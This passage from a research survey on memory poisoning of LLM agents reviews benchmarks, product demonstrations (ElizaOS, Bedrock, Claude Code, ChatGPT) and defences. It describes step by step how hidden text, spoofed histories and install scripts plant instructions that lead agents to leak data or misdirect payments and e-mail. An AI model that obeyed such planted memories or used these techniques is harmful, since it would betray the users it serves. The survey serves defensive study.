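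MINJA also requires a memory that several users share. If each user has a separate store, the attacker only poisons their own. Dong and colleagues argue that shared stores are common because an agent benefits from a large collection of examples, and they cite several research agents. Their commercial example, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is weaker because it lets OpenAI use conversations for training, which is different from retrieving one user's records during another user's task. The attack is more plausible for an assistant that serves a whole hospital, company or customer-support team from one store.

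For agents that keep a separate memory store for each user, Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could take over the victim's account. With that access, the attacker can usually read or change the victim's data directly, so MINJA would add little apart from persistence.

### MPBench: four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores and assume an attacker who can only place text in pages, documents, e-mails or tool outputs. They distinguish four channels through which such text can enter memory:

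- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something.
- The agent follows a standing rule in its system instruction, such as a rule to save important information.
- The program condenses a long conversation into a summary and stores it.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill.

They then list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a sentence came from. Another two are in the prompts, where the rules for saving are vague and the rules for summarising ignore where text came from. The other five are in the surrounding system:

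- Nothing checks a record before storage.
- Text from all sources shares one context.
- An attacker can trigger a summary by making a document long enough.
- Nothing inspects new skills.
- An agent that refines its skills may build further steps around a poisoned one.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell gives the write rate, the use rate and their product.

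| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save | Instruction | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | Instruction | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Claim repeated across the input | Summary | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| False fact that sounds worth saving | Standing rule | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
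| Invented record of a past success | Standing rule | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Extra step in a new skill | Skill | Not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

The products average 5.3% for OpenClaw and 42.7% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. Hermes saves more readily than OpenClaw and always loads its memory. The automatic loading seems to matter more, since Hermes's average write rate is about twice OpenClaw's, while its average use rate is nearly four times as high. But the comparison covers only two agents, so other design differences could be responsible.

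In the e-mail, Slack and web browsing tests, the hostile text came in a block labelled as untrusted data, which may have made the agents more careful than usual. But in every test, the later request concerned the same subject as the planted record, which made retrieval more likely.

### GhostWriter: a colleague's new e-mail address

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a personal assistant that reads the user's e-mail and calendar. One of the attacks in their study, which they call GhostWriter, works like this:

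1. The user receives an e-mail saying that a colleague's address has changed.
2. The assistant processes incoming mail automatically, and its memory system saves the new address.
3. Later, the user asks the assistant to e-mail the colleague.
4. The program retrieves the saved address, and the assistant sends the message to the attacker.

The e-mail doesn't need to contain a suspicious command, since a real colleague with a new address would send much the same message. An assistant that never saved such updates would do its job badly.

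Torres and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios and ran each five times on five memory systems and four inexpensive models. Before each attack, the memory contained five simulated working days. They also rewrote the hostile messages until their embeddings were close to those of real e-mails on the relevant subject from the public Enron archive.

The memory systems saved the false content about 98% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they later retrieved it in about 94% of tests. The activation rate, which Torres and colleagues describe as activation after retrieval, averaged about 60%. If that rate covers only retrieved memories, the false content would be saved, retrieved and activated roughly 55% of the time (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60).

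ExpeL, a memory system that stores past runs as examples, had the lowest activation rates, between 28% and 63%. Torres and colleagues suggest that its agent treats memories as precedents rather than facts. But ExpeL was also the most vulnerable to an ordinary prompt injection within one session, which succeeded 92% of the time against ExpeL and almost never against most of the other systems.

Memory systems stored that ordinary injected text about as often as the GhostWriter messages, but agents acted on it in later tasks at most 16.7% of the time. The text wasn't written to match a later request, so the program rarely retrieved it. A high write rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an attack is dangerous.

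*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack in which one crafted e-mail leaves a dormant instruction in the agent's memory. When the user later discusses a sensitive topic such as finance or health, the instruction makes the agent send private information to the attacker.

### Sleeper memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid false statements about the user in documents that the user asks the assistant to process. Examples include a preference for a certain brand and a standing wish to upload exported files to a certain address. To find effective wording, the researchers used one model to propose texts and another to explain why failed attempts hadn't worked. This produced a template that an attacker can reuse with different documents and false memories.

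The table gives write rates for 500 false statements about preferences, beliefs or behaviour and 200 about actions. The first number in each pair is for assistants that save memories themselves, and the second is for assistants with a separate memory manager that monitors the conversation.

| Model | Preferences and behaviour | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 80.4% | 97.0% / 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 75.0% | 91.5% / 46.5% |
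| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 86.4% | 88.5% / 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% / 78.8% | 81.0% / 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 54.2% | 67.0% / 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 13.6% | 6.5% / 5.5% |

How often the program retrieved the false memory depended mostly on whether the later request was related to it. The program retrieved it for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

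Once the program had retrieved an action memory for a related request, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. This is the study's headline range, but it leaves out the write phase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is at the bottom of the range with 60%, yet its end-to-end rate is far lower, because it saved so few of these memories:

$$0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 3.7\%$$

With related requests, Pulipaka and colleagues report complete rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for actions and 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and behaviour. No rate exceeded 5% with unrelated requests.

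The attack also worked when tried by hand on the public chat websites, planting the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These attempts reused attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the figures confirm that the method works on real products but don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

### MemoryDojo: one planted text and many later tasks

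Most of these studies test a planted memory with a single later request or conversation, chosen to be relevant or irrelevant. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues instead followed one hostile instruction through a series of later tasks. The benchmark has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with up to 60 tasks in a sequence. In the main tests, the agent reads the instruction during the first task.

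The table covers 93 sequences that each stay within one of these areas, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The last column gives results after another model improved the hostile text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Same, with improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
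| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Mem0 and Graphiti had almost the same rate for different reasons. Mem0 often failed to store the instruction. Graphiti stored it nearly every time, but its search returns short facts about relations, which often did not include the instruction.

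The planted text also spread to new records, for example when an agent saved a run in which it had carried out the instruction. In 8.0% of the tasks where A-Mem retrieved poison, it retrieved only these later copies, so deleting the original record would not have helped. The share was 13.3% with the improved text.

Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the attack, in sequences that mixed the four areas. The share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the instruction fell to 5.3% with Memora, 4.7% with A-Mem and zero with Letta. But the agent carried it out at least once in 45.2% of the Memora sequences, because a long sequence offers many opportunities to do so.

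### MemPoison and AgentLAB

Two studies use the name MemPoison. One is the attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues that survives rewriting by memory systems. The other is a benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026). *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats* covers 1,227 cases, ten models and three kinds of memory. In its cases, false content arrives from the user, a tool or another agent, and a later question tests whether it changes the answer.

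Without defences, the agents gave the attacker's answer in 62.6% of cases on average, and between 54.7% and 66.9% depending on the model. When nothing was planted, they answered correctly 94.4% of the time, and nearly all other responses were mixed or unclear. The planted content therefore caused almost all of the false answers.

Gao and colleagues divide the attacks into three levels:

- In the first level, a single record is plainly harmful, such as a false address for a company's servers. These attacks succeeded in 45.4% of cases.
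- In the second level, the attacker spreads the content over several harmless-looking records, for example one saying that a new server exists, one that it is faster, and one giving its address. These succeeded in 51.7% of cases. The agent usually has to retrieve several of the pieces together, which limits the attack.
- In the third level, a record applies only in a certain situation, such as preparing the monthly financial report. These succeeded in 76.7% of cases, perhaps because the test question creates exactly the situation that the record describes.

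*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes memory poisoning among five kinds of multi-turn attack. The benchmark has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. In the memory attacks, hidden text in e-mails, code comments or product descriptions creates false preferences. In one example, the agent's memory falsely records that the user routinely automates uploads. When the user asks for each line of a file to be posted, the agent publishes a social security number along with the harmless lines.

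These attacks fully achieved their goal in 34.6% of cases with Llama 3.1, 38.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 48.0% with Qwen 3, 51.3% with GPT-5.1, 63.3% with GPT-4o and 67.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. To confirm that the tasks were harmful, Jiang and colleagues checked that a GPT-5.1 monitor refused them. Other models might have carried out some of these tasks without any poisoned memory, so the attack may not account for all of the successes.

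### Does summarising remove the poison?

Summarising and fact extraction remove a lot of crude poison but preserve text that resembles what the memory system is meant to keep.

*Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, has the clearest comparison of a simple attack with an optimised template. The simple attack puts the false memory in an invented user review. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the assistant saved it 79.0% of the time when the model controlled its own memory, but only 5.4% of the time with a separate memory manager. For the optimised template, the rate fell only from 96.2% to 86.4%. Wang, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. Their attack succeeded against rewriting systems, while AgentPoison's odd trigger words failed. They attribute this to their poisoned memories fitting the goals of the systems that process them.

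Gao and colleagues found that memory stored as separate facts was the hardest to poison, followed by summarised notes, and that unchanged chunks of text were the easiest. Storing facts or summaries only partly reduced poisoning. Likewise, Mem0's fact extraction kept out about 39% of the hostile texts in MemoryDojo, but only 23% after the attacker's model had adapted them.

Attackers can also exploit the way agents summarize information. In MPBench, repeating a claim made it look important, and Hermes wrote such claims into memory 85.2% of the time. Rewriting can also make a false claim more convincing by dropping the words that would have raised doubt. For example, "the supplier says its bank details have changed" in an e-mail might become "the supplier's bank details have changed". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examines how consolidation turns hearsay into confident facts in this way.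 To separate this effect from differences between agents, the study used the same model to extract facts in every Mem0 test and varied only the model that later made the decision.

### Are more capable models harder to poison?

The benchmarks don't show a consistent trend. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was the most vulnerable model and GPT-4o the least, with two 8-billion-parameter models in between. In AgentLAB, attacks succeeded least often against Llama 3.1 and only slightly more often against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. Torres and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B with the MemoryOS memory system often failed to carry out the requested task, which also made the attack fail.

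Resistance to ordinary prompt injection may not extend to memory attacks. In AgentLAB, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never carried out a task injected within a session, but the memory attack succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. The two attacks had different goals, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

The program around the model also affects how many false memories are saved. GPT-5.5 saved almost every false preference in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed comparatively resistant to false memories about actions, even in more permissive setups. Pulipaka and colleagues think this may be due to its safety training.

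*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu, 2026) tested the effect of model size more directly by comparing four models. The memories were outdated rather than planted. In the relevant tests, a reliable tool always had the correct value, so the agent had no need to trust its memory. The larger models resisted a plain outdated note better than the smaller ones did, but a note that looked recent harmed them more.

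That matters for poisoning because an attacker can word a false record so that it looks new, although Hu didn't test this. Adding metadata to the memories helped all four models but fully restored performance only in the larger ones. Resolving the conflict before the model saw the memory restored performance in all four.

### Where the results agree

| Study | Reported rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
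| MINJA | 76.8% | Later queries misled after 10 or 15 attack queries, including failed ones |
| MPBench, Hermes | 64.7% | Average use rate, only when the write succeeded |
| GhostWriter | About 60% | Activation on a request that the attacker had in mind |
| *Hidden in Memory*, actions | 60% to 89% | Use after successful retrieval, related requests only |
| MemPoison benchmark | 62.6% | False answers, in cases that reviewers had checked could enter memory |
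| AgentLAB | 34.6% to 67.3% | Malicious goals fully achieved |
| MemoryDojo, A-Mem | 21.0% | All later tasks in the sequence |

Many of these rates are close to 60%, but the similarity is partly a coincidence because they have different denominators. MemoryDojo's figure is low mainly because it counts individual tasks. Counting sequences with at least one successful attack instead more than doubles A-Mem's rate, which reaches 71.0% with the improved text.

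Despite these differences, relevance to the task mattered a great deal across the studies. False memories rarely affected unrelated requests in *Hidden in Memory*, and in MemoryDojo an instruction about one area, such as banking, had less effect on tasks in another. No memory system or model in the studies was immune in every setting.

The experiments differ on whether writing the poison to memory or using it is the harder step. The agents in MINJA and GhostWriter and most systems in MemoryDojo stored nearly everything, so the later steps limited the attack. For false memories about actions in Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing was the main obstacle. A defence that only blocks writes would therefore help most in agents that save almost everything. Sonnet's remaining weakness is that it still acts on 60% of retrieved memories.

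## Reports from deployed agents

The attacks in the previous sections mostly ran on agents that researchers had set up for testing. Reports about real products can show whether such attacks also work outside a benchmark, but some are stronger evidence than others. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product using their own accounts and data. An observed attempt comes from someone with a real motive, such as a company that wants more customers. Documented harm would mean that a poisoned memory had caused an identifiable user to lose money or data.

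By late 2026, published demonstrations of memory poisoning covered at least five products: ElizaOS, Amazon Bedrock Agents, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Gemini. Microsoft had also found 50 prompts that real companies had used to try to plant memories favourable to themselves. None of these reports identifies a user who was harmed. This is weak evidence that nobody was, because someone who receives a biased recommendation may never find out why they received it.

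A successful demonstration proves that an attack path exists. In the earlier notation, $P(W)$, $P(R \mid W)$ and $P(A \mid W \cap R)$ were all above zero for the product version and settings tested. Researchers rarely publish the number of failed attempts, so the demonstration doesn't show how large these probabilities are. It also can't show how often real attackers use the path.

### OWASP's definition

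In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten security risks for AI agents. The sixth, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines it as poisoning document stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour "across sessions or agents".

ASI06 is broader than memory poisoning in the sense used so far, because a case can fit it even if the agent saves nothing to memory. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems separates the two cases in its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. One subtype adds instructions to the agent's memory, and the other relies on earlier messages in the same conversation.

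OWASP's example for ASI06 is an attack on Google's Gemini. According to Sotiropoulos, crafted text entered Gemini's long-term memory and led to wrong answers weeks later. When the list launched, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that its risks were "not theoretical". The Gemini case supports this claim for the attack path, but neither account names a victim.

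### ElizaOS: a false history planted on Discord

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. When Patlan and colleagues studied it in early 2025, its bots together managed over $25 million. ElizaOS stored all conversations in one database, which it shared between users and between apps such as Discord and X. The attack used this shared history:

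1. On Discord, the attacker sends a message that imitates ElizaOS's own record of past conversations. The false record contains the attacker's wallet address, and the message ends with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answers only the question about flowers, but the program stores the whole message.
3. On X, a user asks the agent to transfer some cryptocurrency.
4. The program retrieves the shared history, and the agent sends the money to the attacker's wallet.

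This transfer took place on a test network, where the currency has no value. Patlan and colleagues also got ElizaOS to send a small amount of real cryptocurrency, but they used an ordinary prompt injection in a reply on X. The study therefore doesn't show memory poisoning causing an agent to send real money.

Marking text from X as data, as in the sandwich defence, stopped the ordinary injection, but failed if the bot's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel. The shared history then held a correct record of that transfer, which the attacker didn't have to plant. Patlan and colleagues think this record made the attacker's request look like normal business.

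They also tested direct memory injection on a related agent for the Cosmos blockchain. An instruction written into the agent's database redirected a test transfer to the attacker. They recommend integrity checks on stored context, so that only verified data influences the agent's decisions.

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure how often attacks succeed, which a case study can't do. It has 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attacks. Prompt injection almost never worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model they tested. They placed the false memories directly in the model's input, so the memory injection rates don't account for whether an agent would store and retrieve those memories. They also began the prompt injections with an "important message" introduction from an older benchmark, but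 introduced the memories with a neutral phrase, so some of the gap may reflect how easily models recognise a familiar type of attack.

Fine-tuning protected against memory poisoning much better than warnings did. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on blockchain requests that included poisoned memories. The success rate of 121 attacks on single-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, whereas warnings in the system instruction stopped only about 30% of attacks. The fine-tuned model also completed slightly more tasks when there was no attack. It is less clear whether the protection would hold for longer tasks or against an attacker who knew about the training.

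### Amazon Bedrock Agents: a poisoned summary

ElizaOS stored the attacker's message word for word, but the agent attacked in Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) stores only summaries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built this agent, a travel chatbot, on the commercial service Amazon Bedrock Agents and used Amazon's default instructions.

1. The attacker persuades the user to give the chatbot a link to a guide to national parks. The page contains text that a human reader can't see.
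2. The chatbot reads the page and answers the user's question normally.
3. When the session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation, including the text of the page. The hidden text imitates the markers that separate the conversation from the instructions for summarising it. The model therefore mistakes part of the page for its own instructions.
4. The summary presents the attacker's instruction as one of the goals of the session, and Bedrock stores it.
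5. Several days later, the user books a flight. Bedrock adds the stored summary to the system instruction. The agent books the flight, but it also puts the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opens it.

This attack gave new instructions to the model that selects what to keep in memory, whereas most attacks on consolidated memory use text meant to look like information worth keeping. Amazon also instructed that model by default never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably made it less likely to leave things out.

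Each user of the chatbot had a separate memory, so the attack affected one person, whereas a false record in ElizaOS could affect everyone who used the agent. But keeping memories separate depends on setting permissions correctly. Unit 42 also warns that the starter toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore platform automatically creates access roles that could expose one agent's memory to another.

Unit 42 doesn't consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent it by turning on existing protections. One is Bedrock Guardrails, a filter with a policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, so the demonstration doesn't test Amazon's claim. Another protection is a pre-processing step in which a model checks whether the user's input is safe. That step might well miss this attack, because the user's message contained only a harmless-looking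 link and the hostile text arrived later, with the linked page.

### Claude Code: an install script that edits memory

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes about each project in files on the user's computer. The version that Cisco tested copied the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt.

In Cisco's attack, a user asked Claude Code to set up a repository. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. During the installation, a script ran automatically and overwrote the memory files of every project. The script also added a hook, a command that runs before every prompt and puts its output into the model's input. It also changed a setting to turn automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it.

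When Cisco then asked the agent where to store an API key (a secret code that gives access to an online service), the agent recommended a source file that would go into the repository. A sound answer would have warned against this, because anyone with access to the repository could read the key.

In this attack, an ordinary program, rather than the model, wrote the memory files. A program with that much access could also have stolen the user's keys directly. Poisoning the memory lets the attacker keep giving the user bad advice in other projects, and that advice appears to come from a trusted assistant.

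In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system instruction. This gives poisoned memories less authority but doesn't stop a script from editing memories. Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately allows scripts running as the user to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) presents this case as a real example of ASI06. Its author co-leads the ASI06 entry and took part in Cisco's research, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

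### ChatGPT and browser agents

The earliest of these demonstrations was on ChatGPT. Patlan and colleagues cite a 2024 blog post whose author used untrusted content to add false memories to their own ChatGPT account and delete real ones. Manual tests in *Hidden in Memory* planted false memories on the ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites in most attempts, which suggests that the problem persisted into 2026.

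For browsers with built-in agents, the evidence goes no further than the preconditions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner found.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a prompt filled in from the link. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these prompts also tell the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source, and the most aggressive add a paragraph of advertising. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

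Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes the method easy to copy. One package, CiteMET, provides ready-made code for the buttons, and Microsoft found such tools advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

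The count covers only the start of the attack.

| What has to happen | What Microsoft published |
|---|---|
| A company distributes a link with a memory request | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies |
| A user clicks the link | A method for finding clicks, but no count |
| The assistant saves the memory | An illustration with a fictional website |
| The memory changes a later recommendation | Invented scenarios |

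In one of Microsoft's scenarios, a finance director commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted memory. Microsoft observed attempts to plant such memories but no purchase of this kind, although it writes that "this isn't a thought experiment". It says the effect of the prompts varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

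The count also doesn't measure how many people the links reached, because a prompt counts once whether a company sent it to ten people or a million. The number of affected users is unknown and could be zero. The sample left out links that appeared only on websites, so the number of companies using the method is probably higher than 31.

Even simple figures have changed in retelling. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently mistaking a count of prompts for a count of companies.

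Unlike hostile text on a web page, these links put the request to remember the company in the box where the user normally types, which makes it a direct prompt injection in the earlier table. A system that separates the user's instructions from outside content could easily treat the request as the user's own. If the program saved the origin of each memory, it might record the user as the source. Like the e-mails in the GhostWriter experiments, the request also resembles something a user could legitimately want.

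### Forcepoint's travel assistant

Some published cases are hypothetical. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an August 2026 article from the security company Forcepoint, describes a company's travel assistant that reads a web page about flight delays. Hidden text on the page names a fake emergency booking service. The assistant stores this as a fact and recommends the service a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

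Faizan labels the example a concept, and the accompanying program contains no language model. The program searches the page for a few fixed phrases, saves the text that follows them, and repeats that text when someone asks about travel. The hidden text contains those phrases, so the program's rules guarantee that the attack succeeds, and the result provides no evidence about real assistants.

The program also has a defended version that rejects memories with a risk score of 50 or more. An unconfirmed memory starts at 25 points, and a single word such as "support" or "booking" adds another 25. This rule blocks the false booking service, but it would also block an airline's real support address if the user hadn't confirmed it.

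### Memory controls and tests across sessions

These products give users and developers some control over memory. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can view their saved memories, delete individual ones, or turn the feature off. Microsoft says it also filters known injection patterns and monitors continuously, but it gives no success rates for these protections. According to Unit 42, developers using Bedrock can keep memories for up to 365 days, change the instructions for summaries, and log every prompt and response.

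A list of saved memories helps only if the user reads it and recognises the false entry. An instruction to send bookings to an unknown server would stand out, but a note that a certain website is a trusted source looks like an ordinary preference. Logs likewise help only if someone examines them after a booking that appeared to succeed.

These cases also show that a vendor's own injection test needs to span at least two sessions. A tester who stopped after the Bedrock chatbot's first session would have counted the attack as a failure, because the chatbot answered the question about national parks correctly and sent nothing to the attacker. To detect such attacks, the tester has to close the session so that the program writes its memory, then give the agent a related task in a new session. Checking the stored summary between the sessions would separate the write rate from the use rate.

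## Tests of defences that screen, score or compare memories

A defence against memory poisoning can screen records before the program stores them, rank or remove them when the program retrieves them, or check the agent's plan before it acts. CUPMEM works at storage, and relevance gates work at retrieval. The defences below judge a record by its content, its source or its agreement with other records. Researchers tested most of these defences on chat histories and medical databases.

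### Screening records before storage

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the default defences of Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis checks each text in up to four stages before storing it:

1. It enforces limits on length and format.
2. It looks for passwords, card numbers and other sensitive data.
3. It looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
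4. A language model classifies the text if it comes from an untrusted source or meets certain other conditions.

The attack used plain false statements. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted chat exchange gives the number as 15. A language model wrote three such exchanges for each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories. The model was given the question and the right answer, but it made only one attempt and got no feedback from the screen.

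The screen blocked none of the 360 exchanges. They made up 1.2% of the stored records, yet the share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A planted record ranked first in the search results for every question.

The same screen did well against prompt injection. With all four stages, it caught 83.2% of the hidden instructions in a standard test set and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-sounding words. The first three stages alone caught 62.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which the abstract mistakenly pairs with the 83.2%. Two common detectors flagged 42.8% of the same harmless sentences. An agent that used them to screen its memory would lose many legitimate notes about security.

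A filter can look for signs of a prompt injection, such as a command addressed to the model. But it can't tell from the text alone whether "You have 15 playlists" or "You have 20 playlists" is true, because both sentences have the same form. Only the user's account shows which is correct. Comparing the sentence with an older record would help only if the number hadn't changed since.

Karunanidhi concludes that no filter can reliably detect false facts from the text alone. This seems right for facts like the number of playlists, but it applies less to attacks that need a visible instruction, such as one to send data to an unknown server.

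### Trust scores that fall with age

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, by Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, tests a defence that gives each record a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model rates whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question. Other checks search for known attack phrases and compare the agent's answer with the dataset's correct answer, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. The defence allows only records with a high enough score into memory.

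The program also uses the score when it retrieves records. It lowers each score according to the record's age, leaves out records whose score falls below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

The researchers attacked a medical-records agent with 101 MINJA-type queries, which try to make the agent confuse one patient with another. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the defence considered 23 records and rejected them all, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it considered 151 records and stored 82, of which 54 were poisoned.

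Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend careful tuning of the threshold, but tuning alone couldn't have kept the poisoned records out in the Gemini run, because the guard model was overconfident about them. Every stored record, including the 54 poisoned ones, scored 1.0 and every rejected record scored 0.40 or less, so any threshold in between would have let in the same 54.

The age rule made no difference in either run, because GPT-4o-mini's memory was empty and all 82 records in the Gemini run stayed above the retrieval threshold. Like sorting by date, such a rule may favour a newly planted record.

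### MINJA with legitimate records already in memory

The same study repeated the MINJA attack without a defence and varied what the memory held beforehand.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

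Only two of the six legitimate records concerned the targeted patient, but they resembled the later question more closely than the poisoned records, which also contained a second patient's number. When the program retrieved more records, the poisoned ones reached the model more often.

MINJA's success therefore depends heavily on what else is in memory, as its designers also found when they added ordinary questions. The re-test covered only one pair of patients and one question, and its search compared spelling instead of meaning. It also used only two to four attack queries, far fewer than the original experiments. Legitimate records protect only the subjects they cover, so an attacker could choose a subject the agent has no records on.

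### Several defences on the same attacks

Gao and colleagues' MemPoison benchmark includes both defences from that study, input moderation and trust-scored memory. The table shows how often agents gave the attacker's answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | All attacks | One false record | Content split over several records | Record that waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
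| Ranking by source reliability | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Input moderation | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Trust-scored memory | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Consistency check on writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge on writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checks run when a memory is written caught most of the single false records but missed more of the split and waiting ones, whose parts look harmless when stored. Ranking memories by source worked well only against split records, probably because that attack fails if any piece is missing from the results.

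These filters did far better than the Aegis screen, partly because the attacks contained more for them to detect. In the benchmark's example of a single false record, the server address contains the word "attacker". Each case also begins with a harmless conversation, which may have given the consistency check a true statement for comparison.

With every defence in the table, agents still completed about 93% to 94% of the clean tasks. But the clean runs leave out the planted update without putting a true one in its place, so they can't show whether a defence would also reject an accurate report that a server had moved.

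### Adding a trust bonus to similarity

If screening misses a false record, the program can still rank it below records from better sources. Aegis adds a bonus for the source to the similarity score $S$ from the first section:

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s\,S(q, v_m) + w_t\,T(m)$$

The trust value $T$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted material such as web pages. (The full formula has three more terms, including one for age. The example below assumes they are equal for all records.)

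Suppose the user asks what the cat should eat, and memory contains the four records in the table. The similarities are invented, except for the 0.32 gap between the planted note and the user's lower-scoring note, which is the advantage that Karunanidhi measured for false statements worded like the question. The weights are the default setting of Aegis ($w_s = 0.60$, $w_t = 0.15$) and a stronger one ($w_s = 0.45$, $w_t = 0.35$).

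| Record | Source | Similarity | Score, small bonus | Score, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's note about the cat's food | Trusted | 0.55 | 0.435 | 0.493 |
| Seller's planted note | Untrusted | 0.87 | 0.522 | 0.392 |
| Vet's e-mail about the cat's diet | Untrusted | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| User's note about a litter tray | Trusted | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

The planted note still comes first with the small bonus. The large bonus puts the user's note first, but it also moves the vet's e-mail below a note about a litter tray. A real memory may hold hundreds of trusted notes no more relevant than the litter tray note, and together they can push the e-mail out of the results.

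In general, an untrusted record outranks a trusted one only if its similarity is higher by more than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

which is 0.175 for the small bonus and 0.544 for the large one. The planted statements' advantage of 0.32 lies between the two.

Karunanidhi measured the effect on the 120 LongMemEval questions.

| Contents of memory | No bonus | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
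| Trusted history and planted false records | 30.0% correct | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Same, with some harmless records marked untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
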